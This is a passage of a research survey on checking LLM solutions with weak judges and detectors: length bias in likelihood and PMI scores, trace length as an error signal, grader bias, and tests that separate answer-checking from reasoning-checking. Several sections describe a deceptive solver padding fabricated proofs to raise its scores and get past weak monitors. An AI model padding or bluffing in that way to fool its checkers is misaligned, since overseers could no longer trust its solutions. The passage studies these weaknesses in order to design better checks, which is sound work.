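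Code lets us compare what solutions do instead of how they read. If a task has only one correct output for each input, and two programs give different outputs on the same input, at least one is wrong. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) define incoherence as the chance that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input. They prove that incoherence is at most twice the chance that a program's output is wrong. An incoherence of 0.3 therefore means outputs are wrong at least 15% of the time.

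The collision index explains what this test misses. For a given input, let E be the chance that a program's output is wrong and C the chance that two wrong outputs match. Two programs disagree if exactly one is wrong, or if both are wrong in different ways:

incoherence = 2E(1 − E) + E²(1 − C)

If E is 0.5 and C is 0.4, the incoherence is 0.65. If every program is wrong in the same way, E and C are both 1, and the incoherence is zero.

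Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each task in two sets of short Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval, and ran the programs on about 1,000 generated inputs per task. Of the tasks with some wrong outputs, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. The method raised no false alarms, as the proof implies. A disagreement shows that some program is wrong, but not which one.

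Roughly a third of the faulty tasks therefore went undetected. When the programs never disagreed, their outputs were still wrong 19% of the time on MBPP, compared with 30% across all tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%.

More varied sampling caught more errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes the model output less probable tokens more often, increased the detection rate from 54% to 81%. Generating 50 programs per task instead of 10 increased it from 72% to 81%, at about five times the cost.

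Running a program tests its output, not the reasoning behind it. Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the largest value of abc for any sum s. The symmetry argument leads to the formula (s/3)³, which is right for every positive s, so no test input would expose the invalid step.

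## How solution length distorts the scores

A vote over final answers ignores solution length, but most of the other scores depend on it. Two sound solutions to the same problem can get very different scores because one is longer, and a solver can improve a fabricated solution's score by padding it. Dividing by length reduces this distortion but introduces another. Ignoring length can also be a mistake, because models' wrong solutions are often longer than their right ones.

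### The arithmetic of each score

The table describes four invented solutions to one problem. For the PMI columns, the weak model first reads another, sound solution.

| Solution | Tokens | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood per token | PMI | PMI per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 200 | −240 | −1.20 | 60 | 0.30 |
| The same, with 200 tokens of padding | 400 | −300 | −0.75 | 64 | 0.16 |
| Fabricated | 1,000 | −1,200 | −1.20 | 80 | 0.08 |
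| Final answer only | 10 | −12 | −1.20 | 4.2 | 0.42 |

None of the four scores ranks the plain sound solution first. The bare answer comes first on log-likelihood and on PMI per token, the padded solution on log-likelihood per token, and the fabricated one on total PMI.

Summed log-likelihood falls with every extra token, so a sound 400-token solution that also averaged −1.20 per token would score −480, which is 240 below the equally good 200-token one. The broken step in the earlier 400-token example lowered the sum by only 6.8 nats. Six ordinary tokens at −1.20 each lower it by 7.2, so a sound solution six tokens longer would score worse than the flawed one.

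Averaging has the opposite problem because it can favor longer solutions. The padding in the table is easy to predict, like a restatement of the problem, and averages −0.30 per token. It raises the solution's average from −1.20 to −0.75 without adding any mathematics. Padding also dilutes errors further. In a 2,000-token solution, an error that lowers the total by 6.8 nats would lower the average by only 0.0034. Even without padding, the average could improve with length because the model has more context for predicting later tokens.

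Scoring only the most surprising token prevents this dilution, but a longer solution is more likely to contain a surprising token by chance. If one routine token in a thousand gets a probability below 0.01, at least one such token appears in 18% of sound 200-token solutions and 63% of sound 1,000-token solutions. *MARS* keeps all the tokens but weights each by how much it contributes to the meaning of the answer, given the question. Doing this for a derivation would require a model that can tell which tokens matter to the argument, and a weak model may not be able to.

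Total PMI grows with length, so a fabricated solution of 1,000 tokens that gain only 0.08 nats each scores 80, above the honest solution's 60. Dividing by length ranks these two correctly but gives the highest score to a ten-token solution that states only the answer, with no reasoning. Nine of its tokens gain nothing, but the probability of the tenth, the number itself, rises from 0.015 to 0.99 once the weak model is given another solution containing the same number. This adds 4.2 nats, or 0.42 per token.

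It is also unclear which length to divide by. Suppose a 200-token solution and a 1,000-token solution have a PMI of 60 with each other. That is 0.30 per token of the short solution but 0.06 per token of the long one. One way to avoid the choice is to set aside a few solutions as fixed targets and score every other solution by how much it raises their log-likelihood. Every candidate is then scored on the same tokens, so the targets' length doesn't affect the ranking. But this uses PMI in only one direction, which makes errors in the weak model's probabilities matter more. A long candidate can also still score higher because it contains more for the weak model to use.

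If a judge checks each step separately and passes a solution only when every step passes, it is more likely to wrongly reject longer solutions. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps would pass 82% of sound 10-step solutions but only 45% of sound 40-step ones. Errors don't compound this way when the judge gives the whole solution a single score.

Some solutions are too long for the weak model's context, and some software then drops the excess without warning. The judge's input will lack the conclusion of a proof if the end is cut, and may lack the problem if the beginning is cut. Truncation is more likely with PMI because two solutions have to fit in the context. If the software drops the first solution, conditioning on it hardly changes the log-likelihood of the second, so the PMI is near zero even when the two have much in common.

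The solver also has a token limit. A solution that runs out of tokens has no final answer, so a grader marks it wrong, which makes length appear to predict errors. Althoubi recommends reporting the token limit and the share of truncated solutions separately for each dataset, because pooling the results hides which datasets the limit affects.

### What happens after dividing by length

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how a solver's uncertainty about its own output changes with length. The table gives their slopes on GSM8K, with each quantity and the length normalised.

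| Quantity | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Summed surprise | +0.42 | +0.32 |
| Average surprise per token | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Average entropy per token | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Accuracy | −0.28 | −0.19 |

Summed surprise rose with solution length, as expected of a sum. Dividing by length should have removed this effect, but the two averages fell as solutions grew longer. Accuracy fell too, so the solvers looked more confident on longer solutions even though those were less reliable. The bias was smaller than with the sum, but its new direction made errors harder to catch. Both averages also fell with length on nearly all of the translation datasets and on news summaries, so the pattern is probably not specific to arithmetic.

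*U-Space* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause by keeping the question and the answer fixed and lengthening the reasoning between them, without adding information that should change the model's certainty. The uncertainty estimates still changed, some rising and others falling depending on how each one combined its token scores.

A similar trade-off appears in multiple-choice tests where a model selects the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains that two common corrections address different problems. Dividing an option's score by its number of characters addresses the advantage of short options. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) addresses the advantage of options that are probable whatever the question is, so there is no reason to expect it to remove a length bias too.

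Either correction can make results worse. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested models with a billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The English model got 71.6% right with summed log-likelihood, 66.6% after dividing by characters, 65.7% after dividing by tokens and 61.2% with PMI. The four methods ranked in the same order for a Spanish model. Dividing by tokens also widened the gap between the two languages from 5.3 to 8.0 points.

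Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, wrote questions about photographs in which the correct description was either shorter or longer than the wrong ones. Length normalisation and PMI helped when the correct option was short and hurt when it was long. Anyone applying these corrections would have to know in advance whether the correct option was short or long, and none of the remedies in the study worked well enough for practical use without that information.

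Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, describes the per-token average as replacing a bias toward short options with one toward predictable options. The study applied three scoring rules to the same choices, and the rules often disagreed. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also had to decide between summed and normalised scores when comparing sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. A summed log-probability favours the shorter sentence, but normalising also changes some preferences because of length rather than grammar.

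Dividing by token count can also make two weak models' scores harder to compare, because their tokenizers split formulas differently and can produce quite different token counts for the same solution. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing by bytes when comparing the probabilities that several language models assigned to the same text.

### Whether judges prefer longer text

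Solution length can affect a judge's score even though the formula for the score doesn't include length. Whether extra length raises or lowers the score depends on the judge and on what the extra text is.

*Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested six automatic graders on translations that professionals had corrected, adding more correct text to go from one passage to five. All six gave the longer text a lower score in every language tested. On a 100-point scale, scores dropped by 5.4 to 13.5 points for Qwen3-8B and by 1.8 to 8.6 for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The language model graders list errors and add up the penalties, so a small rate of false alarms would lower scores as the text gets longer, much as it does for a judge that checks each step.

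Another experiment compared short and long versions of the same content, keeping only the 1,759 pairs in which two professional annotators agreed that the versions were equally good. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B preferred the shorter version about half the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred it only 41% to 42% of the time. A judge that prefers a wordy version of a short proof could therefore still take points off a proof that needs many steps.

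The neutral results for the small models are less reliable because Llama's output was readable for only 731 of the pairs and Qwen's for 940. Failures became more common as the texts got longer, so a small judge might fail mostly on long derivations.

Fein and colleagues ran the closest test on mathematics, changing the length of correct solutions while keeping them correct. They tested five reward models, which developers train to score responses the way people would. For each GSM8K problem, they took a correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words), and a longer version of the correct one (477 words). A scorer without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct one is short or long.

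None of the five models reliably preferred the correct solution regardless of length. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, performed at chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but usually preferred the correct solution when it was the longer one. Testing it only with long correct solutions would have wrongly suggested that it could recognise good mathematics. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the bias towards long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

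Subtracting the direction in each model's activations that separates long correct solutions from short ones largely removed the bias. In a further test, each reward model picked one of 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem. The correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length within a problem from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of correct picks rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The bias was small among one solver's ordinary solutions, so removing it couldn't help much. The correction would matter more with a solver that deliberately varied the length of its solutions.

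In the multiple-choice study by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, the short descriptions also contained fewer details, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show a preference for long text. On one set of bird photographs, GPT-4o was right 71% of the time when all four descriptions were long, 63% when all four were short, and 45% when only the correct one was short. Part of the drop from 71% to 45% therefore comes from having less detail to go on. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the missing detail explains the whole drop, since its accuracy was 54.5% both when all the descriptions were short and when only the correct one was. Shortening a solution also removes content, so a test that doesn't account for this can wrongly indicate a length bias.

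### When length is itself evidence

The length of a trace, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer, can sometimes help indicate whether the answer is correct. In the *U-Space* data, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. The length distributions overlapped a great deal, so length was more informative about groups of answers than about any particular answer.

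Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested length on its own as a detector. They compared six reasoning models with the Qwen2.5 models they were built from, using ten datasets of mostly factual or multiple-choice questions. By Althoubi's summary, the AUROC of trace length was 0.62 to 0.79 for the reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for the base models. On average, this was within 0.02 or 0.03 of the AUROC from asking a model how confident it was. Adding the two signals gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons among the larger models, so length contained some information that the stated confidence did not.

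Devic and colleagues found that the link between length and errors remained after they adjusted for problem difficulty, which increases both. It also remained after they adjusted for a length bias that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, can introduce. They point to tokens at which the model is very unsure what to write next, often words such as "maybe" and "wait". A model that keeps reconsidering writes more of these tokens, and its trace gets longer.

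They conclude that training a model to reason changes the relationship between length and accuracy, but Althoubi's results make this doubtful as a general rule. On MATH-500, length had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 for all eight model configurations. The average was 0.87 with reasoning and 0.88 without, and the highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. Althoubi had predicted the opposite before running the analysis.

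The two studies are consistent if the answer format matters more than the training. In Althoubi's data, length scored between 0.76 and 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and between 0.52 and 0.80 on multiple choice, a range that contains all of Devic and colleagues' results. Solutions to open-ended problems vary much more in length, so length provides more information for ranking them.

Lucky guesses also limit how well any signal can perform on multiple-choice questions. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond's four-option questions correctly, and Althoubi estimates that 53% of those correct answers were guesses. If a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one, no signal taken from the model's own output could have an AUROC above 0.735 on these questions.

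The MATH-500 figures for counting tokens should worry anyone with a new detector. Gulati and Wunder's judge scores had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 on MATH problems, and even 0.85 is not obviously better than counting tokens. The numbers aren't directly comparable, though, because their solvers were different.

Solution length probably works mostly because it separates hard problems from easy ones. That is useful for deciding which problems an expert should look at, but it doesn't mean length is useful for choosing between two solutions to the same problem. Length didn't help in Althoubi's weighted votes.

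Length also transfers badly between benchmarks. In Althoubi's study, the AUROC of length was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500, across all eight configurations. In six of the eight, this was the largest fall of any signal in the study. Two of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, so the change of format accounts for some of the fall.

The direction can reverse on other tasks: *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models did slightly better when they wrote more. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score, which combines the share of its claimed relationships that were right with the share of real ones it found, was 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest quarter. The effect was weak, and the correlation was statistically significant for only two models. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a different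 signal based on hedging and self-checking, also describes trace length as an inconsistent signal across models.

Fabricated reasoning gives two more reasons for caution. First, the weak model may not have access to the trace, since many hosted solvers return only a finished solution, and the length of a tidy write-up may have little to do with how much difficulty the solver had. Second, all these studies labelled only final answers, and an invalid argument for a right answer can easily be shorter than a valid one. The symmetry argument for abc, for example, is three sentences long because it skips the part that needs proving.

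### When the grader shares the bias

Testing a detector requires grading answers as correct or incorrect, and a program often does the grading. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show that if the detector and the grader are both sensitive to answer length, the detector looks better or worse than it is.

ROUGE-L, a common grader, scores an answer by the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "July 1969" and the model answers "In July 1969". Two of the answer's three words match, and both of the reference's words appear, so the F1 score is 0.80. If the model answers "The first landing on the Moon took place in July 1969", only two of its eleven words match and the score drops to 0.31. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the grader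 marks this correct answer wrong because it is long.

Suppose there are 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 60 of each are correct. Length doesn't predict correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.50. If the grader wrongly rejects half of the correct long answers, 60 short answers but only 30 long ones are labelled correct. Ranking shorter answers higher now gives an apparent AUROC of 0.65. A summed log-likelihood also favours short answers, so the same grading errors would inflate its AUROC somewhat.

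Santilli and colleagues prove that grading errors unrelated to the detector's score only add noise and, at worst, pull the AUROC toward 0.5. Errors related to the score distort the ranking of detectors, and collecting more data doesn't correct this. They evaluated eight detectors with seven graders, on four models and four sets of factual questions. Simple length baselines were competitive when the grader compared words or text embeddings, but came last when the grader was a language model. The language model graders also agreed best with human labels on 450 of the answers.

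Most of the mathematics results in this field come from matching the final answer exactly, which avoids most of the distortion from length. Length can still affect the scores because a grader that can't find an answer in a response marks it wrong. Althoubi notes that such responses tend to be longer, especially from the Gemma models, which inflates the AUROC of length on multiple-choice questions.

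The risk is greater for labels of whether the reasoning is sound, which matter most here. A person reading a 60-step proof has more places to find a fault than in a six-step one, but may also be more tired by the end. Length could also influence a language model that supplies the labels, just as visible reasoning sways weak judges. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as both grader and part of the detector, because its mistakes would then appear in both the labels and the detector's scores. Their advice to prefer language model graders is based on short factual answers, so it should be checked against human readers before being applied to proofs.

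### Checking a score for length effects

These checks need a set of solutions with trustworthy labels. Each can also remove real signal, so it makes sense to report the original result next to the corrected ones.

The first step is to compute the AUROC of length alone on the same solutions. Althoubi argues that a signal that doesn't beat length hasn't been shown to measure anything else. Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" had an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.47 after Althoubi adjusted for length. However, discarding every score that doesn't beat length can be too strict, because a score that only equals length overall may still catch errors that length misses, as stated confidence did in Devic and colleagues' experiments.

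The next step is to sort the solutions into bands of similar length and compute the AUROC within each. If 80 of 100 short solutions and 40 of 100 long ones are correct, a detector that only tells short from long has an AUROC of 0.71 over all 200 solutions and 0.50 within each band. A detector that responds to the reasoning should keep most of its advantage over chance within the bands. Each band has to be narrow enough that length hardly varies, but still contain a fair number of both correct and wrong solutions. If the solver writes more because it is stuck, length is itself a sign of trouble. Comparing within bands removes that sign, so the score will look less useful than it would be in practice.

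Length bands still mix easy and hard problems. To control for difficulty too, an evaluator can pair each correct solution with a wrong one of about the same length for the same problem, and count how often the correct one scores higher. This is the strictest of the comparisons and the closest to choosing between two solutions in practice. It excludes every problem that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong, which may be most of them. It also excludes problems on which the wrong solutions are always longer, so the remaining pairs can be unusual. A score that helps mainly by identifying hard problems will fail this test, though an expert could still use it to decide where to look.

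Regression corrects for length without discarding any solutions or requiring labels. It fits a line that predicts the score from length, then subtracts the prediction from the actual score. For example, if average surprise on a set of solutions follows the line 1.3 − 0.0005 × length, a 600-token solution with a surprise of 1.10 is 0.10 above the line, and a 200-token solution with 1.15 is 0.05 below it. After the correction, the long solution looks more suspect than the short one, even though its raw score is lower.

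Vashurin and colleagues developed this correction, and they were aware of what it can wrongly remove. On GSM8K, accuracy really does fall with length, so subtracting the whole trend would discard useful information. They therefore used labelled solutions to estimate how accuracy changes with length and added that trend back:

corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − (uncertainty predicted from length) − (accuracy predicted from length)

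The ratio used to measure the result is 0 when rejecting the most uncertain answers works no better than rejecting random ones, and 1 when it works perfectly. Correcting for length raised the ratio for average surprise from 0.30 to 0.38 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.25 to 0.36 with Gemma 2 9B, but hardly changed it for summed surprise. The best corrected method scored only slightly higher than the best uncorrected one, at 0.40 against 0.36 for Llama and 0.40 against 0.39 for Gemma.

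Some of that improvement may come from adding the accuracy trend back, which uses labels to make length a predictor of errors, rather than from a cleaner score. Average surprise originally changed with length in the opposite direction to the error rate, so the added trend could improve it most. Summed surprise already changed in the same direction as the error rate. Both results are what we would expect if the added trend accounted for much of the improvement.

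The shape of the fitted curve is another choice. On Czech-to-English translations, the ratio for Llama's average surprise was 0.42 without a correction, 0.52 with a straight line, 0.42 with a quadratic curve and 0.54 with a cubic. Vashurin and colleagues warn that a straight line may not be enough for multi-step reasoning. Fein and colleagues point out that a line fitted to many problems at once can still leave a length bias among solutions to the same problem, so anyone choosing between such solutions should check the correlation between length and score within each problem.

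Regressing out length can also remove a real effect of doubt, whatever curve is used. If doubt makes a model hedge and reconsider, and this makes the trace long, then removing length removes the effect of doubt too. Hedge counts perform at chance once length is removed, which is consistent both with this account and with Althoubi's conclusion that they only ever measured length.

The most direct test is to lengthen individual solutions without changing their arguments and score them again. One can restate the problem, write out routine arithmetic in full, or add a summary at the end. If the score depends on the reasoning, it should hardly change. The test should use several kinds of padding, because padding can change more than length. Four true but irrelevant sentences made Tu and colleagues' judges much less likely to accept an answer, and a few extra lines of algebra would probably not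 have had that effect.

Evaluators should test fabricated solutions the same way as sound ones, because a deceptive solver has a reason to pad them. They should report how many fabricated solutions change from "suspect" to "accepted" at the threshold they plan to use, since a small average change in the score can still move many solutions across it.

Shortened versions are harder to make well. Removing repetition should not change the score, but removing a step the proof needs should lower it, and a model asked to shorten a proof may fail to distinguish the two. It may also repair the argument or introduce an error without flagging the change. Someone has to read at least a sample of the edited solutions, or the test will count a justified drop in score for a broken proof as length bias.

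## Whether a score depends on the reasoning or only on the final answer

A detector can do well without evaluating the argument, by recognising which final answers are likely to be right. Suppose a solver writes 1,000 solutions. Of these, 630 are sound, 300 have wrong answers, and 70 reach the right answer by invalid steps. A detector that checks only the answer gives a high score to the 700 solutions with right answers and a low score to the other 300. Its AUROC for separating sound from unsound solutions is (300 + 35)/370, or 0.91, although it can't tell any of the 70 from a sound solution.

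Most of the scores covered so far could partly depend on the final answer rather than the reasoning. A judge may solve the problem and compare answers, and two solutions with the same answer help predict each other's last lines. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that the tokens of a final answer can have high probability even when the reasoning is poor, so its method scores only the reasoning. Leaving out the final answer helps less if the answer also appears in the reasoning.

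### Changing the answer but not the working

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two controls. Force replaces every final answer with the correct one, in a standard format, and leaves the reasoning unchanged. Remove deletes the steps that state the answer. In both cases, a solution that originally had a wrong answer still counts as wrong.

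A detector that evaluates the working should remain informative under both controls. A careful reader might even find Force easier, because the new answer can contradict the line before it. Real solutions sometimes contain the same kind of contradiction. In an example from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, a model solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes the correct answer, x = 73.

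Zollicoffer and colleagues tested seven existing detectors and their own, called TRACT, on ten samples per problem from each of five solvers. The table gives the average AUROC over the solvers.

| Detector | MATH-500, Force | MATH-500, Remove | GPQA-Diamond, Force | GPQA-Diamond, Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches between answers | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Semantic negentropy (agreement in meaning) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
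| RACE (consistency of reasoning and answers) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| BERTScore (word-by-word similarity) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Absence of contradictions | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TRACT | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The first two detectors compare answers, so they have nothing to compare when Force makes all the answers identical. RACE's failure is more revealing because RACE is meant to evaluate reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond with Gemma-3-27B, its AUROC was 0.59 under Remove and 0.24 under Force, where it usually ranked wrong solutions above right ones. The last two existing detectors in the table changed little between the controls, but their scores on GPQA-Diamond were near chance under both.

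None of the eight detectors uses log-likelihoods or judge scores. Anyone with an answer key could run the same controls on those.

### A detector that counts surface features

TRACT combines eleven features of wording and layout, without using another model. Its suspicion score rises if hedging becomes more frequent, step lengths become erratic, one sample is much longer than the rest, or the samples use different vocabulary halfway through and at the end. It ignores steps that announce the answer. TRACT has the highest averages in the table, which is encouraging for such a simple method, but they don't show that it evaluates the argument.

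On MATH-500, the TRACT features that mainly compare vocabulary had an AUROC of 0.80 on their own, about the same as all eleven features together. The last step before the announcement often contains the answer, so TRACT may also be partly comparing answers. Its AUROC wasn't fully stable either. The average on MATH-500 was 0.79 before the controls, and with GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, it fell from 0.81 to 0.69 under Force.

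Solution length may explain much of the rest. With Gemma-3-27B on MATH-500, TRACT had an AUROC of 0.83 on unmodified solutions, while Althoubi's token count reached 0.93 with the same solver and benchmark. TRACT also gives one score to the whole set of samples, so the score can be used to identify a difficult problem but not to choose between two solutions to it.

Zollicoffer and colleagues say that their controls are necessary checks, but that passing them doesn't guarantee that a detector verifies the logic. The Remove control, for example, leaves many clues to the answer. If it deletes the last sentence of the symmetry argument for abc, the claim that the three numbers are equal remains, and the answer, 64, follows immediately.

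*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) applies a stricter test to models that answer questions with a chain of reasoning in their context. Deleting explicit answer statements from the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and cutting progressively more from the end lowered it gradually. If a detector's AUROC dropped suddenly when the conclusion was cut, the detector would probably be relying on the conclusion.

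### Right answers with trivial flaws

Force and Remove still label solutions by their original answers, so the symmetry argument counts as correct. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, test graders on solutions like this one, which have right answers but invalid reasoning. Their VAIR dataset (short for valid answer, invalid reasoning) contains 1,001 solutions to school and competition problems, each with one of four flaws:

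- **Missing premise:** the problem no longer includes a fact that the solution uses.
- **Shuffled reasoning:** the steps are in random order.
- **Missing reasoning:** the solution lacks an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning:** Gemini 3 Flash wrote a solution that asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 meaning flawless. Each could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. Each also gave full marks to at least 90.5% of sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of solutions with wrong answers. But GPT-5 marked down only 51.6% of the VAIR solutions, and the older o1 only 25.2%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%.

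Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 American adults, who solved 80.8% of their problems and rejected 74.5% of the flawed solutions, a gap of about six percentage points. The comparison with the models somewhat favours people, because people saw only GSM8K problems and the models did worse on the harder MATH problems. People also rejected 17% of sound solutions. Averaging accuracy on flawed and sound solutions gives 79% for people, between 71% and 74% for GPT-5, and at least 87% for Claude Fable 5.

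Some of the flaws are debatable. GPT-5.4 gave full marks to a shuffled solution because it found no logical flaw, although it called the order "not ideal". That is reasonable under a loose rule for soundness, but the grading instructions were stricter and included an example of a shuffled solution that deserved only 1 point.

People were close to chance at detecting missing steps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) found similar leniency in a model that checks whether proofs are complete. This checker and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 17 solutions. The checker had wrongly accepted 10 of them that lacked an important step, although most of those 10 used an approach that could plausibly have worked.

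Results for smaller models are more relevant to weak judges. The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions that each of two smaller models rejected. It also shows the accuracy of a probe, a linear classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on each model's internal activations.

| Flaw | Qwen3-4B verdict | Qwen3-4B probe | GPT-OSS-20B verdict | GPT-OSS-20B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 88.3 | 95.8 | 93.7 | 97.3 |
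| Missing premise | 63.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 66.4 |
| Missing reasoning | 13.7 | 65.5 | 41.1 | 56.9 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 17.2 | 84.1 | 22.8 | 84.0 |

Circular reasoning is probably the closest of the four to a fabricated derivation, and even Qwen3-4B caught most of it. But these solutions cite made-up principles such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and a bluff that arose naturally would be harder to spot.

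Checking each step separately doesn't solve the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained to score individual steps, marked down 67.8% of the VAIR solutions and accepted 79.3% of the sound ones, for an average about the same as GPT-5's. It caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step.

Sun and colleagues suspect that the training labels are partly responsible. Developers often label a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A capable model can repair a gap in the reasoning and still reach the right answer, so a flawed step can get a good label. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, found that extra steps and confident phrases can also distort the scores from scoring models of this kind, even when the final answer stays the same.

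### Evidence that models check the answer first

Sun and colleagues argue that a right answer biases graders toward accepting the reasoning. When they had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the graders' written reasoning, it found many cases where the grader solved the problem, confirmed the answer, then missed the flaw or made an excuse for it. For example, DeepSeek-R1 noticed that a solution had skipped a subtraction but concluded that the student must have done it "internally". Such excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

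However, when Sun and colleagues labelled 100 examples by hand, they found that the grader had followed the solution's steps in 62 of them rather than solving the problem first. The automatic labels matched the hand labels only about three-quarters of the time.

Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on GPT-OSS-20B's activations for sound solutions that the model accepted and flawed ones that it rejected. The probe classified new examples of these two kinds with 89% accuracy but did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. As the model reasoned about these flawed solutions, a similar set of probes estimated the probability that the solution's reasoning was valid. The estimate started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict.

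For sound solutions, the estimate was close to 1 throughout. A judge score computed before any reasoning might therefore separate the two groups better than the final verdict does. Nobody has tested this, and a probe's estimate is not the same as the probability of the word "correct". In Sun and colleagues' results, a probe trained on all the groups caught 84% of the solutions with shuffled steps, while GPT-OSS-20B rejected only 23%. This is evidence against their conclusion that a linear probe can't separate accepted flawed solutions from sound ones.

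The last experiment added 1 to the final answer of each flawed solution that a model had accepted. It then copied the activations for the new answer into the model's run on the original solution. Between 52% and 86% of verdicts changed to "incorrect", depending on the model.

This shows that the verdict depends on the answer. It is weaker evidence that a right answer stops models from noticing flaws, because a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution whatever its reasoning. In one example, the model rejected the altered solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and did not object to the empty argument.

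Hiding the answer from the judge would be a more direct test. In one condition, Yeadon and colleagues had judges review a solution one step at a time, with the later steps hidden and no reference answer. In another, they gave judges the reference answer and asked them to reconsider, while a control group reconsidered without it. Comparing these two groups separates the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of reconsidering. Hiding the answer should work best with a weak judge and a hard problem, since a judge that can solve the problem can work out the answer anyway.

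### Expert-annotated errors as test material

The flaws in VAIR are trivial by design. The five *FindTheFlaws* datasets from Recchia and colleagues contain subtler errors, with expert annotations.

| Dataset | Contents | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 corrupted correct solutions, and the researchers revised the results |
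| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts rewrote most of them |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions | GPT-4 made the errors unprompted, and doctors described them |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for opposite answers, and experts checked each sentence |
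| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 planted bugs and wrote arguments about each program, and programmers checked the arguments |

GPQA Diamond Plus is probably the best match for a solver that intends to mislead. Recchia and colleagues asked its experts for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. But they also required each deceptive solution to reach a wrong answer, so a detector could do well by checking only the answer. In Modified TheoremQA, only four corrupted solutions reach the right answer.

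Part of Python650 would make a balanced test in which knowing the right verdict on a program doesn't help. It consists of 633 arguments that all give the right verdict, 314 for faulty reasons and 319 with reasoning that passed human programmers' checks. The programmers identified the reference fault in only 26% of the faulty arguments, although some of the disagreement may come from ambiguity.

The annotations can also show whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at separating flawed from correct solutions, but much worse at identifying the error. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar mismatch when models compared two responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response but gave a flawed critique 26% of the time. A judge's score alone can't show whether its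 reasoning was right, so it makes sense to ask the weak model to locate the error in a sample of solutions.

A good test set should also include valid solutions that look unusual. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that models good at checking standard solutions to linear equations often failed on valid solutions that took a different route.

### Testing what a solution helps a model solve

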